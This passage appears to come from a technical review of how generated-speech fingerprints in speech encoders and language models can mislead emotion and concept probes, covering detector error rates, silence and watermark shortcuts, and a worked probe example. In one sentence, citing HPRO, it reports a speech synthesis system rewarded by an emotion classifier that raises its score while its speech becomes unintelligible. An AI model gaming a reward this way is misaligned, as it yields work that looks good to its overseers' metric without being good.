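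Seven further attacks used generated speech filtered to fool a detector or a speaker-verification system. For these attacks, the EER stayed above 20% at every layer.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the pooled EER of 6.07%. The pooled threshold allows fewer false alarms than the thresholds that give each of these attacks its own EER, so at the pooled threshold the classifier misses at least 20% of the clips from each of the seven filtered attacks and at least 30% from each of the three text-to-speech attacks. With equal numbers of clips from all sixteen attacks, the pooled miss rate would be at least $(7 \times 20 + 3 \times 30)/16 \approx 14\%$. Both sets of numbers can be right only if the ten hard attacks supply less than about a third of the generated clips. It would be unwise to rely on the exact value of 6.07%, but the improvement with depth does not depend on it.

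To find out what the better layers represent, Mallat and colleagues measured how strongly each layer correlates with 17 acoustic features. Most correlations peaked around layer 7 and then declined. The correlation with the spectral centroid, a measure of how bright a sound is, reached 0.96 there. But the correlations with jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio kept rising. Between layer 0 and layer 12, jitter rose from 0.52 to 0.89, shimmer from 0.53 to 0.90, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio from 0.55 to 0.94. Because vocoders tend to get these small irregularities of the voice wrong, Mallat and colleagues attribute the good detection in late layers to them.

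The correlations are consistent with that account but don't establish it. If synthesis systems differ in jitter, any layer that separates clips by system will correlate with jitter, whatever feature it uses. And the correlation with voice quality is highest at layer 12, where detection is already getting worse.

In two-dimensional t-SNE maps of the activations, speech from different systems overlaps at layer 1 and forms a separate cluster for each system at layer 6. At layer 11, the systems lie along a continuous arc with natural speech at one end, which Mallat and colleagues interpret as a scale of vocal naturalness. The arc appeared with every random seed and setting they tried, but t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances, so the overall shape is weaker evidence than the clusters. The clusters are also more worrying for a researcher who generates angry clips with one system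 and neutral clips with another, because a probe on a middle layer could easily tell her two classes apart by system instead of emotion.

### Available information and used information

These classifiers show that a linear probe can detect the difference between generated and natural speech. Whether an anger probe uses that difference depends on whether the synthesis traces vary with the anger label.

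Even within a detector, the parts that look important can differ from the parts the output depends on. Won built a detector on a frozen copy of WavLM-Large, the bigger version of the encoder, and then disabled parts of the detector. It receives layers 6 to 18 by two routes. One is a plain average of the thirteen layers. The other is an attention mechanism that weights each layer using 152 hand-designed measurements of the clip, such as jitter and phase statistics.

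The attention weights concentrated on layers 6 to 8 and barely changed when Won resampled the test clips. Earlier studies had located the useful information in lower and middle layers. To test whether the detector finds the traces of synthesis in the layers with the most attention, Won deleted one layer at a time from the attention route and measured how much the EER rose. For replayed speech, deleting a layer with more attention tended to raise the EER more, with a rank correlation of 0.62 across the thirteen layers ($p = 0.03$). For generated speech, there was no evidence of a relation (correlation −0.28, $p = 0.35$).

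A second experiment helps to explain the difference. When Won switched off the whole attention route, the EER for replayed speech rose from 2.00% to 2.76%, but for generated speech it fell from 2.19% to 1.52%. The plain average already held everything the detector needed for generated speech. Since the attention route contributed nothing there, deleting one layer from it can hardly show where the useful information is, especially as that layer remains in the average. Won also points out that neighbouring layers carry similar information and can make up for a missing one. The study is a good argument against treating attention weights as an explanation, but it does not establish which layers of WavLM-Large are needed to detect generated speech.

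### From the encoder into the language model

Many speech language models use encoders trained for speech recognition. At least one such encoder retains information about whether speech is generated, though its training might be expected to discard anything unrelated to the words. Xiao and Dang trained probes on frozen features from the encoder of Qwen3-ASR, a speech recogniser. Its average EER for detecting generated speech was 14.7%, close to the 13.3% for an encoder built for anti-spoofing. It did slightly better than the anti-spoofing encoder at distinguishing whether two generated clips came from the same system, with an EER of 24.7% against 26.4%. Audio tokenizers, which convert speech to discrete codes, lost much of both kinds of information. Models that take in such codes may be less exposed to the fingerprint, although each model would need testing.

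Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, studied the difference between generated and natural speech inside a language model. To transcribe telephone calls between bank customers and agents, they connected WavLM-Large to Llama-3.2-3B, a text model with 28 layers, through a small trained projector. They wanted to know how far generated speech could replace expensive recordings, so they used Qwen3-TTS to generate speech from the transcripts of the same calls and compared the activations for the recorded and generated versions at each Llama layer.

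One of their measures projects the activations onto their two main directions of variation, estimates a probability density for each class, and computes the shared area:

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\big(p_{\text{nat}}(u),\, p_{\text{gen}}(u)\big)\, du$$

The overlap ranges from 0 for complete separation to 1 for identical distributions. With unaltered audio, it was 0.23 at layers 3 and 14 and 0.78 at layer 28. The values for layers 3 and 14 agree to four digits, which may be a misprint. Labrak and colleagues conclude that the early and middle layers encode the difference and that it collapses in the last layers.

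"Collapse" claims a little too much, because they trained no probe at layer 28. The main directions of variation there probably concern the words, and a smaller difference could lie outside them. Their other main measure, the silhouette score, compares a clip's average distance to its own class, $a$, with its average distance to the other class, $b$:

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

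The silhouette also fell to nearly zero by layer 28, but a linear probe can still separate two classes when the silhouette is that low. Suppose that clips vary independently in 3,000 directions, with a standard deviation of one in each, and that the averages for generated and natural speech are four units apart in a single direction. A good linear probe would misclassify only about 2% of clips, though the silhouette would be about 0.001. A researcher probing the last layer for emotion should therefore not assume that the layer is free of the fingerprint.

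Labrak and colleagues then altered the generated speech in six ways to see which made it most similar to the recordings. The table gives the overlap for each.

| Change to the generated speech | Layer 3 | Layer 14 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.784 |
| White noise, 10 dB below the speech | 0.458 | 0.675 | 0.754 |
| Low-pass filter at 2,000 Hz | 0.395 | 0.465 | 0.822 |
| Pitch raised by two semitones | 0.338 | 0.557 | 0.809 |
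| Band-pass filter, 300 to 3,400 Hz | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.786 |
| Speech sped up by a factor of 1.2 | 0.288 | 0.290 | 0.793 |
| High-pass filter at 400 Hz | 0.243 | 0.261 | 0.759 |

They write that changes to timing and prosody disrupt the separation most, but the table shows that added noise produced the greatest overlap at both layers, roughly doubling it at layer 3 and nearly tripling it at layer 14. Changing the speed had less effect on overlap than any other change except the high-pass filter. The claim about timing rests on the silhouette score, by which the speed change was the most disruptive at about layer 3. Because the two measures disagree this much, the ranking of the filters is not a reliable guide to what the model picks up.

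The larger problem is that all the natural speech came over the telephone, while all the generated speech was clean. The natural recordings scored 2.08 on UTMOS, an automatic measure of speech quality, and the generated clips scored 4.36. The early layers may therefore separate the two mostly by whether the audio came over a telephone, rather than by signs of synthesis. Adding noise helped, which fits this explanation well because noise makes a clean clip more like a phone call. Restricting the clips to the telephone band of 300 to 3,400 Hz helped less, so bandwidth alone does not seem to explain the difference. A fairer comparison would either send the generated speech through a real telephone channel or use clean natural recordings.

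Detectors do rely on the channel when classifying speech. When Xiao and Dang amplified natural ASVspoof 5 clips to the point of distortion, an early version of their detector classified 15.6% of them as generated. The rate dropped to 8.4% after they applied such processing to both natural and generated speech in training.

Labrak and colleagues also added reverberation measured in real rooms to the generated speech. A model trained on all the natural speech transcribed 8.68% of words in real calls incorrectly. Adding an equal amount of generated speech to the training data left the error rate at 8.74%, but adding reverberation to that generated speech reduced it to 8.01%. Reverberation also lowered the generated speech's UTMOS naturalness score to 1.34, below that of the phone calls. Labrak and colleagues argue that reverberation reproduces the irregularities of real recordings and so narrows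 the gap between generated and natural speech. That may be right, but they give no overlap figures for reverberant speech, and speech can become more useful for training without becoming harder to distinguish from a real recording.

### Asking the model

Even if a model's activations contain the difference, the model may not be able to report it. In *ALLM4ADD*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four versions of Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio whether clips from the ASVspoof 2019 test data were real or generated, using five wordings of the question. Average accuracy ranged from 10.3% to 13.6%. A model can score this far below chance by calling every clip real, as Qwen-Audio-Chat did (10.32%), because about nine in ten of the clips are generated. Gu and colleagues also counted undecided answers as wrong. Similarly, in *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought*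 (2026), Qwen2-Audio-Instruct fell below chance because many of its answers did not follow the required format. *Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies close to chance for Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, another model that accepts speech.

Xiao and Dang's test avoids these problems. They asked six newer models to choose between "genuine" and "spoofed", got a usable answer at least 99.7% of the time, and averaged the accuracy on the two classes, so that a constant answer scores 50%. Mean scores over sixteen test sets ranged from 52.1% for Step-Audio-2-mini to 64.7% for Qwen3-Omni. Qwen3-Omni scored 90.2% on the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake set and 76.0% on ASVspoof 5, but 52.4% on LibriSeVoc and 51.2% on SpoofCeleb.

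The WavLM Base probe's 6.07% EER on ASVspoof 5 corresponds to about 94% on the same scale. This comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples and its threshold was set on the test data, while Qwen3-Omni was only given a question. The two results also come from different models.

Xiao and Dang's own system offers a cleaner comparison, although it concerns which acoustic model produced a clip and not whether the clip is generated. They trained three versions with different language models and tested them on combinations of acoustic model and vocoder that were absent from training, where guessing would score 50%. A linear probe on the encoder identified the acoustic model with 84% to 90% accuracy in all three. The accuracy of the spoken-language answers varied far more, with 86% correct for the version using MiniCPM5-2B, 64% for Qwen3-1.7B, and 52% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.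 In the last case, almost none of the information in the encoder reached the answers, much as Koduru and colleagues found for tone of voice.

Training can close the gap. VeriSpoof-Base, the version of Xiao and Dang's model trained on less data, averaged 95.9% on the clips where Qwen3-Omni scored 64.7%. Part of this gain came from adjusting the encoder. But an early variant that used fixed features from two layers of the frozen encoder had an EER of 9.56% on ASVspoof 5, which means the encoder held much of the information before it was adjusted. A researcher therefore can't rule out synthesis fingerprints in her stimuli by asking the model whether they sound synthetic, since a probe may detect differences that the model's answers don't reflect.

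### Unfamiliar systems and recordings

If an encoder had a single direction for "generated", shared by all synthesis systems, one could find it once and check every other probe against it. A detector trained on a few systems should then work on the rest, and Pascu and colleagues' results give an idea of how often that happens. They trained each probe on the six systems in the training and development parts of ASVspoof 2019. The table shows the EER in per cent on that corpus's test part and on three other collections.

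| Frozen encoder | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | TIMIT-based | Fake-or-Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Base | 4.8 | 37.6 | 50.2 | 44.6 |
| WavLM Large | 1.8 | 32.8 | 55.6 | 8.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (trained on LibriLight) | 2.5 | 50.3 | 90.3 | 28.6 |
| XLS-R, 2 billion parameters | 0.6 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 6.8 |

For WavLM Base, the direction that worked well on ASVspoof was nearly useless elsewhere. The wav2vec probe's figure of 90.3% on the TIMIT-based collection means that it consistently scored natural recordings as more synthetic than generated ones. The feature it uses therefore reliably distinguishes the classes in both corpora, but its sign is reversed between them.

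Some of this failure may come from the training corpus rather than the synthesis. In ASVspoof 2019, natural and generated clips differ in bitrate and in the length of their silences, and *Evidence Subspace Projection* (2026) reports that frozen encoders represent such dataset quirks even before any training for detection. In *AUDETER* (2025), detectors lost accuracy on recent text-to-speech systems, but their accuracy on the same system also changed with the corpus of real speech they had to distinguish it from.

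The last row of the table is the best counterevidence. With the largest encoder, one linear direction learned from six systems carried over reasonably well to all three collections, so different systems must leave something in common in its representations. Related systems also resemble one another. VeriSpoof-Plus classified whether two clips shared a source with an EER of 6.2% when both came from new models of familiar architectures, and 15.0% when the architectures were also new.

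"Generated" is probably best thought of as several partly overlapping directions, and how much they overlap depends on the encoder. A detector that finds nothing in clips from a recent synthesiser may be using the wrong one of these directions.

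## How a probe comes to follow the fingerprint

A fingerprint harms an anger probe when it helps separate the angry training clips from the neutral ones, because both methods for finding a direction then give it weight. Whether it helps separate them depends on how the researcher obtained the two sets.

### How the label and the fingerprint become linked

The simplest cause is that the two classes have different origins. A researcher might have plenty of neutral recordings but generate the angry clips because she has no actors, or use one system for neutral speech and another, better at emotion, for anger. Voice conversion can create the same problem less visibly. To get each voice in two accents, she might keep a speaker's own recording for one accent and convert someone else's recording to that speaker's voice for the other. The two clips match in words and voice, but only the converted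 one has passed through a vocoder. Two systems may also differ in the voices they produce. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) points out that text-to-speech systems often have a characteristic voice, which a detector may learn to recognise instead of the errors of synthesis.

Recordings carry a similar risk when each class comes from its own corpus. The emotion probes in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* were trained on such data, and their AUROC passed 0.99 between layers 4 and 8 of the model. Either emotion or the difference between the corpora could explain that result.

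Even when a single system produces both classes, prompting it for the concept can change the artifacts. A system trained mostly on calm reading has few examples of shouting, so its angry speech may contain more errors than its neutral speech. Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find. The closest evidence is the attribution experiment in *Perceptible or Not?*, where an angry prompt made HiggsAudioV3 harder to recognise but had little effect on recognition of CosyVoice 2. We can't tell from a drop in accuracy whether the artifacts increased or only changed.

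A fingerprint that is the same in both classes cancels in the subtraction, but the direction still describes how that one system renders the concept. *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features* (2026) gives an idea of how a system's rendering can depart from human speech. Brazilians from different regions pronounce certain consonants differently, such as an *r* at the end of a syllable. The researchers trained classifiers to label each pronunciation and measured how much the labels varied within an utterance, using Shannon entropy:

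$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of pronunciations of type $k$, and $H$ is zero if the speaker never switches. Switching was more common in generated speech than in natural speech for the final *r* (effect size 0.83) and for the softening of *d* and *t* (0.87), but the difference for the final *s* was not significant. An accent direction computed from such speech could describe a mixture of regional accents that few people have. The switching also helps to identify generated speech, so a system's fingerprint can't always be clearly separated from its rendering of a concept.

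### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose that the activations contain only two numbers per clip. The concept coordinate $c$ measures anger, and the fingerprint coordinate $a$ measures traces of synthesis:

$$c = y + n_c, \qquad a = 3s + n_a$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ for angry clips and $-1$ for neutral ones. The origin $s$ is $+1$ for generated speech and $-1$ for natural speech. Both noise terms have a standard deviation of one and are independent of everything else, so the fingerprint is three times as strong as the anger. Half the clips are angry, and $s$ matches $y$ with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$ the origin is unrelated to the label, and at $p = 1$ every angry clip is generated and every neutral clip is natural.

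Among angry clips, the average of $s$ is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, and among neutral clips it is the negative of that. The class means therefore differ by 2 along $c$ and by $6(2p-1)$ along $a$, which gives the difference-of-means direction and its cosine with the concept axis:

$$v \propto \big(1,\ 3(2p-1)\big), \qquad \cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9(2p-1)^2}}$$

At $p = 1$ the direction is $(1, 3)$, and a clip's score is $c + 3a$. The scores average $+10$ for angry training clips and $-10$ for neutral ones, each with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. A threshold at zero classifies 99.9% of the training clips correctly.

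The researcher then tests the probe on natural recordings, where $s = -1$ for everyone. The average scores are $-8$ for angry people and $-10$ for neutral ones. Both are far below zero, so the probe calls nearly every clip neutral and is right half the time. Moving the threshold to $-9$ raises the accuracy to 62%. A probe that used only $c$ would reach 84%.

| Match between label and origin, $p$ | Cosine with the concept axis | Accuracy on the training mix | Accuracy on natural speech, old threshold | Accuracy on natural speech, best threshold |
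|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 76% | 51% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 99.9% | 50% | 62% |

Testing on held-out clips would not expose the problem at $p = 1$, because those clips have the same link between label and origin. In the middle row, where the link is partial, the direction is less accurate on its own training mix than the concept axis would be, because subtracting means does not minimise errors. A researcher who got 76% would probably conclude that anger is only moderately easy to read from the model.

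The case in which the fingerprint cancels needs one more coordinate, $r$, which measures clipped vowels. The system always clips its vowels for anger and the people in the test do not, so $r = 2y + n_r$ in generated speech and is only noise in natural speech. The probe now gives the fingerprint coordinate no weight, but its direction in $c$ and $r$ is $(1, 2)$, which classifies 99% of generated clips correctly and 67% of natural ones. Moving the threshold doesn't help, and neither would projecting the fingerprint out of the activations.

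### A shifted threshold and a tilted direction

The bottom row of the table reflects two faults. Moving the threshold accounts for the rise from 50% to 62%. That part of the loss was due to a *shift*, meaning that all natural clips scored lower by the same amount and the old threshold no longer fell between the classes. The remaining gap, from 62% to 84%, comes from the *tilt* of the direction. Three quarters of the weight in $c + 3a$ is on the fingerprint coordinate, which contributes only noise in natural speech, and changing the threshold cannot remove that noise.

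The AUROC, or AUC for short, separates these faults. Here it is the probability that a random angry clip scores higher than a random neutral one. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and a common standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, so a shift alone cannot lower it, whereas a tilt does. On natural speech, the concept axis has an AUC of 0.92 and the direction $(1, 3)$ has 0.67.

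A slight tilt can come with a shift large enough to make the old threshold nearly useless. Suppose that one system produces all the training clips and handles anger slightly less well, so that $a = 3 + 0.5y + n_a$. The probe's direction is then $(1, 0.5)$, whose cosine with the concept axis is 0.89. On natural speech, where $a$ is centred on $-3$, the old threshold gives 52% accuracy, but the AUC is 0.90 and a new threshold gives 81% accuracy. A researcher who looked only at accuracy with the old threshold might discard a fairly good direction.

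The AUC has this advantage only if all the test clips have the same origin. If half of each class is natural and half is generated, the direction $(1, 3)$ has an AUC of 0.59, because many neutral generated clips score higher than angry natural ones. If the test set repeats the link from training, the AUC is close to 1. Computing the AUC separately for natural speech and for each synthesis system is safer.

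Only the tilt matters for steering, because steering uses no threshold. Adding the direction $(1, 3)$ to the activations moves them three units along the fingerprint for every unit of anger.

### Logistic regression

At $p = 1$ a logistic regression finds the same direction as the difference of means, $(1, 3)$, and at $p = 0.5$ both find the concept axis. They part company in between. The difference of means ignores how much each coordinate varies within a class, whereas a fitted classifier takes account of it. Linear discriminant analysis, whose result is close to that of logistic regression here, has an explicit formula:

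$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. At $p = 0.75$, a quarter of the clips have the less common origin for their label, which raises the variance of the fingerprint coordinate within each class to $1 + 36p(1-p) = 7.75$. The formula divides the fingerprint's weight by that variance, so the weights are $(1, 0.19)$ instead of $(1, 1.5)$. The cosine with the concept axis rises from 0.55 to 0.98, and accuracy on natural speech with the old threshold rises from 51% to 80%.

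Logistic regression can therefore make good use of counterexamples, such as natural angry clips and generated neutral ones. Averaging over several synthesis systems adds a related kind of variation. At $p = 1$ there are no counterexamples, so neither method can identify the anger coordinate.

Real probes get less of this benefit than the formula suggests. Researchers usually penalize large weights, and a strong penalty moves the solution back toward the difference of means, because when the classes are balanced, the logistic loss falls fastest from zero weights in exactly that direction. There may also be too few clips. Four hundred clips with 4,096 activations each can almost always be separated perfectly, whatever their labels, and the penalty then determines which of the many perfect solutions results.

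Logistic regression can also put weight on a coordinate whose class means are equal, if doing so removes noise that the coordinate shares with the concept coordinate. A fingerprint with the same mean in both classes may therefore still affect a probe fitted by logistic regression, though not one computed by subtracting the class means.

### Silence in the ASVspoof data

Labrak and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how a speech language model represents the difference between generated and natural speech. But anti-spoofing researchers have found many shortcuts in their detectors, which arise through the same mechanism. Those detectors are trained to predict whether speech is generated, and the shortcut is some other property of the files.

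The best-known example is silence. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that natural clips in ASVspoof 2019 begin and end with longer silences than most of the generated ones. Developers usually trim the silence from the speech they train synthesis systems on, so the systems produce little of it. The researchers trained a small network on only the duration of each clip's leading silence. It reached up to 85% accuracy and an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation data. The EER was 31.1% on the development data, because fewer of the synthesis systems there had telltale silences.

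They then trimmed the silence and retrained several detectors. The EER of RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. The EERs of three other networks rose from 5.9–8.3% to 26–27%. Giving these three the duration of the silence as an extra input didn't improve them, presumably because they could already extract it from the audio.

Part of the rise reflects evidence that a detector may fairly use. A recorded silence contains faint noise from the room and the microphone, which a synthesis system may imitate badly. Trimming the silence removes this noise along with the differences in duration. Müller and colleagues make this distinction and object only to the uneven durations.

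One of their comparisons roughly separates the two parts of the rise in error. An LSTM (a recurrent network) had an EER of 35.3% when they trimmed only the evaluation clips, and 27.3% when they trimmed the training clips too. Because the EER does not depend on a fixed threshold, the extra eight points come from the model's learned reliance on silence or from testing it on unfamiliar audio. The larger part of the rise, from about 8% to 27%, comes from information lost when the silence was removed.

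### Adding a cue on purpose

Trimming removes an existing cue whose exact relation to the label is unknown. Researchers can also plant a cue and control that relation. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) altered only one class of the ASVspoof 2019 training clips, for instance by compressing them to MP3 and decoding them again. At test time they altered either the same class or the other one, in which case the cue pointed to the wrong label.

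The simplest detector Shim and colleagues tested, a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) fitted to spectral features, had an EER of 7.92% on unaltered data. The EER fell to 0.00% when the MP3 cue stayed with the same class as in training. When the cue moved to the other class, the EER rose to 97.9% or 99.99%, depending on which class had carried it in training. The same happens in the worked example, where the direction $(1, 3)$ has an EER of 99.4% if the neutral test clips are generated and the angry ones natural. Shim and colleagues also list results for two neural detectors, but both have identical figures in every row, which looks like a copying error.

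In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the neural detector AASIST, trained with RawBoost, which adds random noise and distortion to the training clips. They also altered both classes of test clips after ordinary training, which makes the audio unfamiliar but favours neither label. The table gives the EER in per cent, with the GMM before the slash and AASIST after it.

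| Alteration | Generated clips altered in training and test | Generated clips altered in training, natural clips in test | No clips altered in training, both classes in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00 / 0.52 | 97.85 / 36.03 | 44.83 / 3.71 |
| White noise | 0.01 / 0.01 | 99.99 / 99.95 | 52.55 / 14.71 |
| Non-speech frames set to zero | 0.57 / 0.56 | 90.53 / 27.06 | 65.10 / 1.62 |
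| μ-law encoding | 0.38 / 1.62 | 82.02 / 1.64 | 8.30 / 1.78 |
| Loudness changed | 7.83 / 1.32 | 9.00 / 9.88 | 8.70 / 2.31 |

AASIST's clearest result is in the row for non-speech frames. Blanking frames in both classes gave an EER of 1.62%, so the alteration is nearly harmless in itself, but the EER was 27.06% when the detector had learned to associate blanked frames with generated speech. For the GMM, the effect of the learned association is harder to separate from the effect of the alteration itself, because noise and MP3 compression caused many errors even when they favoured neither class.

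Some cues had little effect. μ-law encoding, a coarse quantisation used in telephony, hardly affected AASIST, possibly because RawBoost's distortions hid it. Changes in loudness were the weakest cue for the GMM. Since the researchers drew a new level at random for each clip, many altered clips were probably as loud as unaltered ones.

To measure how far a cue moves the scores, both papers fit a linear model to each detector's standardised scores $t_i$:

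$$t_i = \mu + d\,y_i + \beta_{\text{nat}}\Delta_i^{\text{nat}} + \beta_{\text{gen}}\Delta_i^{\text{gen}} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for natural clips and 0 for generated ones, and $\Delta_i^{\text{nat}}$ is 0 if the clip received the same treatment as the natural training clips and 1 otherwise. $\Delta_i^{\text{gen}}$ is defined the same way for the generated training clips. The researchers assume the two effects are equal and opposite, $\beta_{\text{gen}} = -\beta_{\text{nat}} = \beta$. The average scores of the two classes then differ by $d + 2\beta$ when the cue stays with its class and by $d - 2\beta$ when it switches to the other class.

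For the GMM with added noise, $d$ was 0.120 and $\beta$ was 0.533. The difference between the classes was therefore about $+1.19$ with the cue in place and $-0.95$ with the cue reversed, and the noise contributed roughly nine times as much to the difference as the synthesis did. This calculation is too simple for some cues. For μ-law encoding, it predicts a difference of $+0.20$ after the reversal, but the EER was about 80%, so most clips were ranked backwards.

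The researchers also varied the proportion of altered test clips and found that errors changed gradually. But in training they altered either all or none of the clips in a class, to save computing time. None of the experiments therefore corresponds to the row for $p = 0.75$, though a partial link is probably more common in real stimulus sets than a complete one.

This kind of shortcut can also arise in real speech that nobody has deliberately altered. Sahidullah and colleagues tested a speaker-verification system on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. Its EER was 0.11% when pairs of clips by the same speaker came from the same recording and 0.69% when they came from different recordings, with the other conditions unchanged. The shared room and microphone made clips from the same recording easier to match.

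### Watermarks

Synthesis systems that watermark their output add a cue to generated speech in ordinary use. Chatterbox, an open text-to-speech system from Resemble AI, adds an inaudible watermark called PerTh to every clip by default. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained the detector AASIST twice on ASVspoof 2019, once on the original clips and once with PerTh added to the generated ones. They trimmed leading and trailing silence, which is why even the detector trained on the original clips has a fairly high EER. Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI.

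| Watermarked test clips | EER after ordinary training | EER after training with watermarked generated clips |
|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Neither class | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Natural only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both classes | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The bottom row is a real example of a shifted threshold. With every clip watermarked, the detector still ranked most of them correctly, and its EER was only 4.5 points worse than the ordinary detector's. But at its original threshold, it classified 58% of natural recordings as generated.

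The second row shows a difference between a neural detector and a linear probe. Adding the same cue to every clip, or removing it, shifts a linear probe's scores by a constant, so its EER would be the same whether both classes had watermarks or neither did. This detector's EER was 17.4% with watermarks on both classes and 31.2% with watermarks on neither. Evidently it used the remaining evidence less effectively when the watermark was missing.

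Müller and Debus then trained a detector on the original clips plus a copy of them with the watermark added to both natural and generated speech. Its equal error rate on unmarked clips was 14.4%, close to the ordinary detector's, and adding a watermark to natural speech changed its false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

They also tested a commercial detector, whose vendor confirmed that the training data had included a lot of speech with the PerTh watermark. It flagged 4 of 100 natural clips without a watermark and 13 with PerTh. It caught nearly all generated clips with or without the watermark, so it had apparently learned the shortcut alongside better evidence. A concept probe could do the same and perform well on most tests while still responding to the fingerprint.

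### Shortcuts and unfamiliar audio

A detector can fail on altered clips because it relied on the feature that changed, or because the audio is unlike its training data. In *Beyond Silence*, Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues (2024) show how large the second effect can be. They measured the EER of AASIST-L, a small version of AASIST, with and without silences longer than 50 milliseconds. It was 1.4% with all silences present, 25.1% with only the test clips trimmed, 18.7% with both sets trimmed, and 35.1% with only the training clips trimmed. In that last case, the detector had no long silences to learn from, so it failed because the test audio was unfamiliar and not because it relied on the length of the silences.

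Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, try to separate the two explanations with a causal graph. Synthesis leaves intrinsic traces $Z$, such as phase errors, and incidental ones $C$, such as short silences or a fixed peak level. Telephone codecs and other channel effects have a separate cause. A detector with internal representation $\hat Z$ has a shortcut if both of these hold:

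$$C \not\perp L \mid \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat Z \not\perp C \mid Z$$

For a detector to use an incidental trace as a shortcut, the trace must predict the label in the training data, and the detector's representation must still depend on it once the intrinsic traces are known. A new codec satisfies neither condition by itself and should harm most detectors to a similar degree.

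For an anger probe, vocoder errors move from $Z$ to $C$, because all traces of synthesis are incidental to anger.

A researcher can check the first condition from the clips alone. Rubio and colleagues compared the distributions of eleven acoustic measurements between natural and generated speech. Measurements of silence separated the two classes strongly in ASVspoof 2019 but hardly at all in the evaluation part of ASVspoof 5, where the organisers had trimmed the silence. They had not trimmed the training part in the same way, so adding that part to the 2019 training data strengthened the link between silence and class.

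Rubio and colleagues tested the second condition by adding four seconds of silence or noise to the clips and measuring the rise in detection cost, a weighted sum of misses and false alarms. All the detectors used the XLS-R encoder. When silence preceded the generated clips, the cost rose by more than 60 times its original value for a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 with RawBoost, and by about half its original value for one whose training also included trimmed clips, codecs and background noise. The researchers conclude that the first detector relied on silence and that the second was free of the shortcut.

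The contrast is smaller than it looks from these ratios. The RawBoost detector went from a cost of 0.004 to about 0.26, and the other went from 0.203 to about 0.30. A third, which kept the encoder frozen, went from 0.109 to about 0.26. All three ended at roughly the same cost, so the ratio mainly reflects how well each did beforehand. Rubio and colleagues acknowledge that training with trimmed clips made the detector considerably worse overall.

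The added silence may also have displaced most of the speech. The detectors were trained on clips of 64,600 samples, just over four seconds. If the test clips were cut to that length too, four seconds of leading silence would leave less than 0.04 seconds of speech to judge. Silence added after the speech would not have this problem, and it still raised the RawBoost detector's cost more than 40-fold, which is better evidence that the detector relied on silence.

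The researchers kept the threshold fixed, so a rise in cost could reflect a shift in the scores, a loss of ranking between natural and generated clips, or both. The cost rose just as much when they put the silence before both kinds of clip, which in a linear detector would only shift the scores. But clips from opposite classes also became more similar in the detector's internal representations after the padding, which suggests some loss of ranking. The EER on the padded clips would have shown how much of the rise in cost a new threshold could undo.

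## Emotion recognition across natural and generated speech

The planted-cue and silence experiments concern shortcuts in detectors of generated speech. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a classifier trained to recognise emotion in natural speech also recognises it in generated speech. They also trained a classifier on generated speech and tested it on natural speech, which is the situation of the researcher in the opening example.

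Developers of speech synthesis systems use emotion classifiers to score how expressive their systems are, and sometimes as a reward in training. *HPRO* (2026), a paper on emotional text-to-speech, warns that a system rewarded this way can raise its emotion score while its speech becomes unintelligible. The scores would also be misleading if the classifiers misclassify the emotion in generated speech.

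### Matching the words and filtering the clips

Most of the experiments use Emotion2vec, a self-supervised emotion encoder trained without generated speech. The natural speech comes from several emotional speech corpora. *AudioFM* (2026) describes TESS as 2,800 clips of two speakers each saying 200 words in seven emotions. In CREMA-D, 91 actors speak twelve sentences. IEMOCAP consists of acted dialogues, and the study uses four of its emotions.

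Ge and colleagues transcribed the recordings automatically and had synthesis systems speak the same words with the same emotion. They used two text-to-speech systems, CosyVoice 2 and IndexTTS 2, and two speech language models, Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice. The language models' first replies were too flat, so the researchers asked them to repeat the answer in, for example, a clearly angry tone. They matched the words because Emotion2vec had already done badly on 3,028 generated sentences written by GPT-4o, and the unfamiliar text may have been the reason. Emotion2vec also did badly on generated speech that used the TESS wording.

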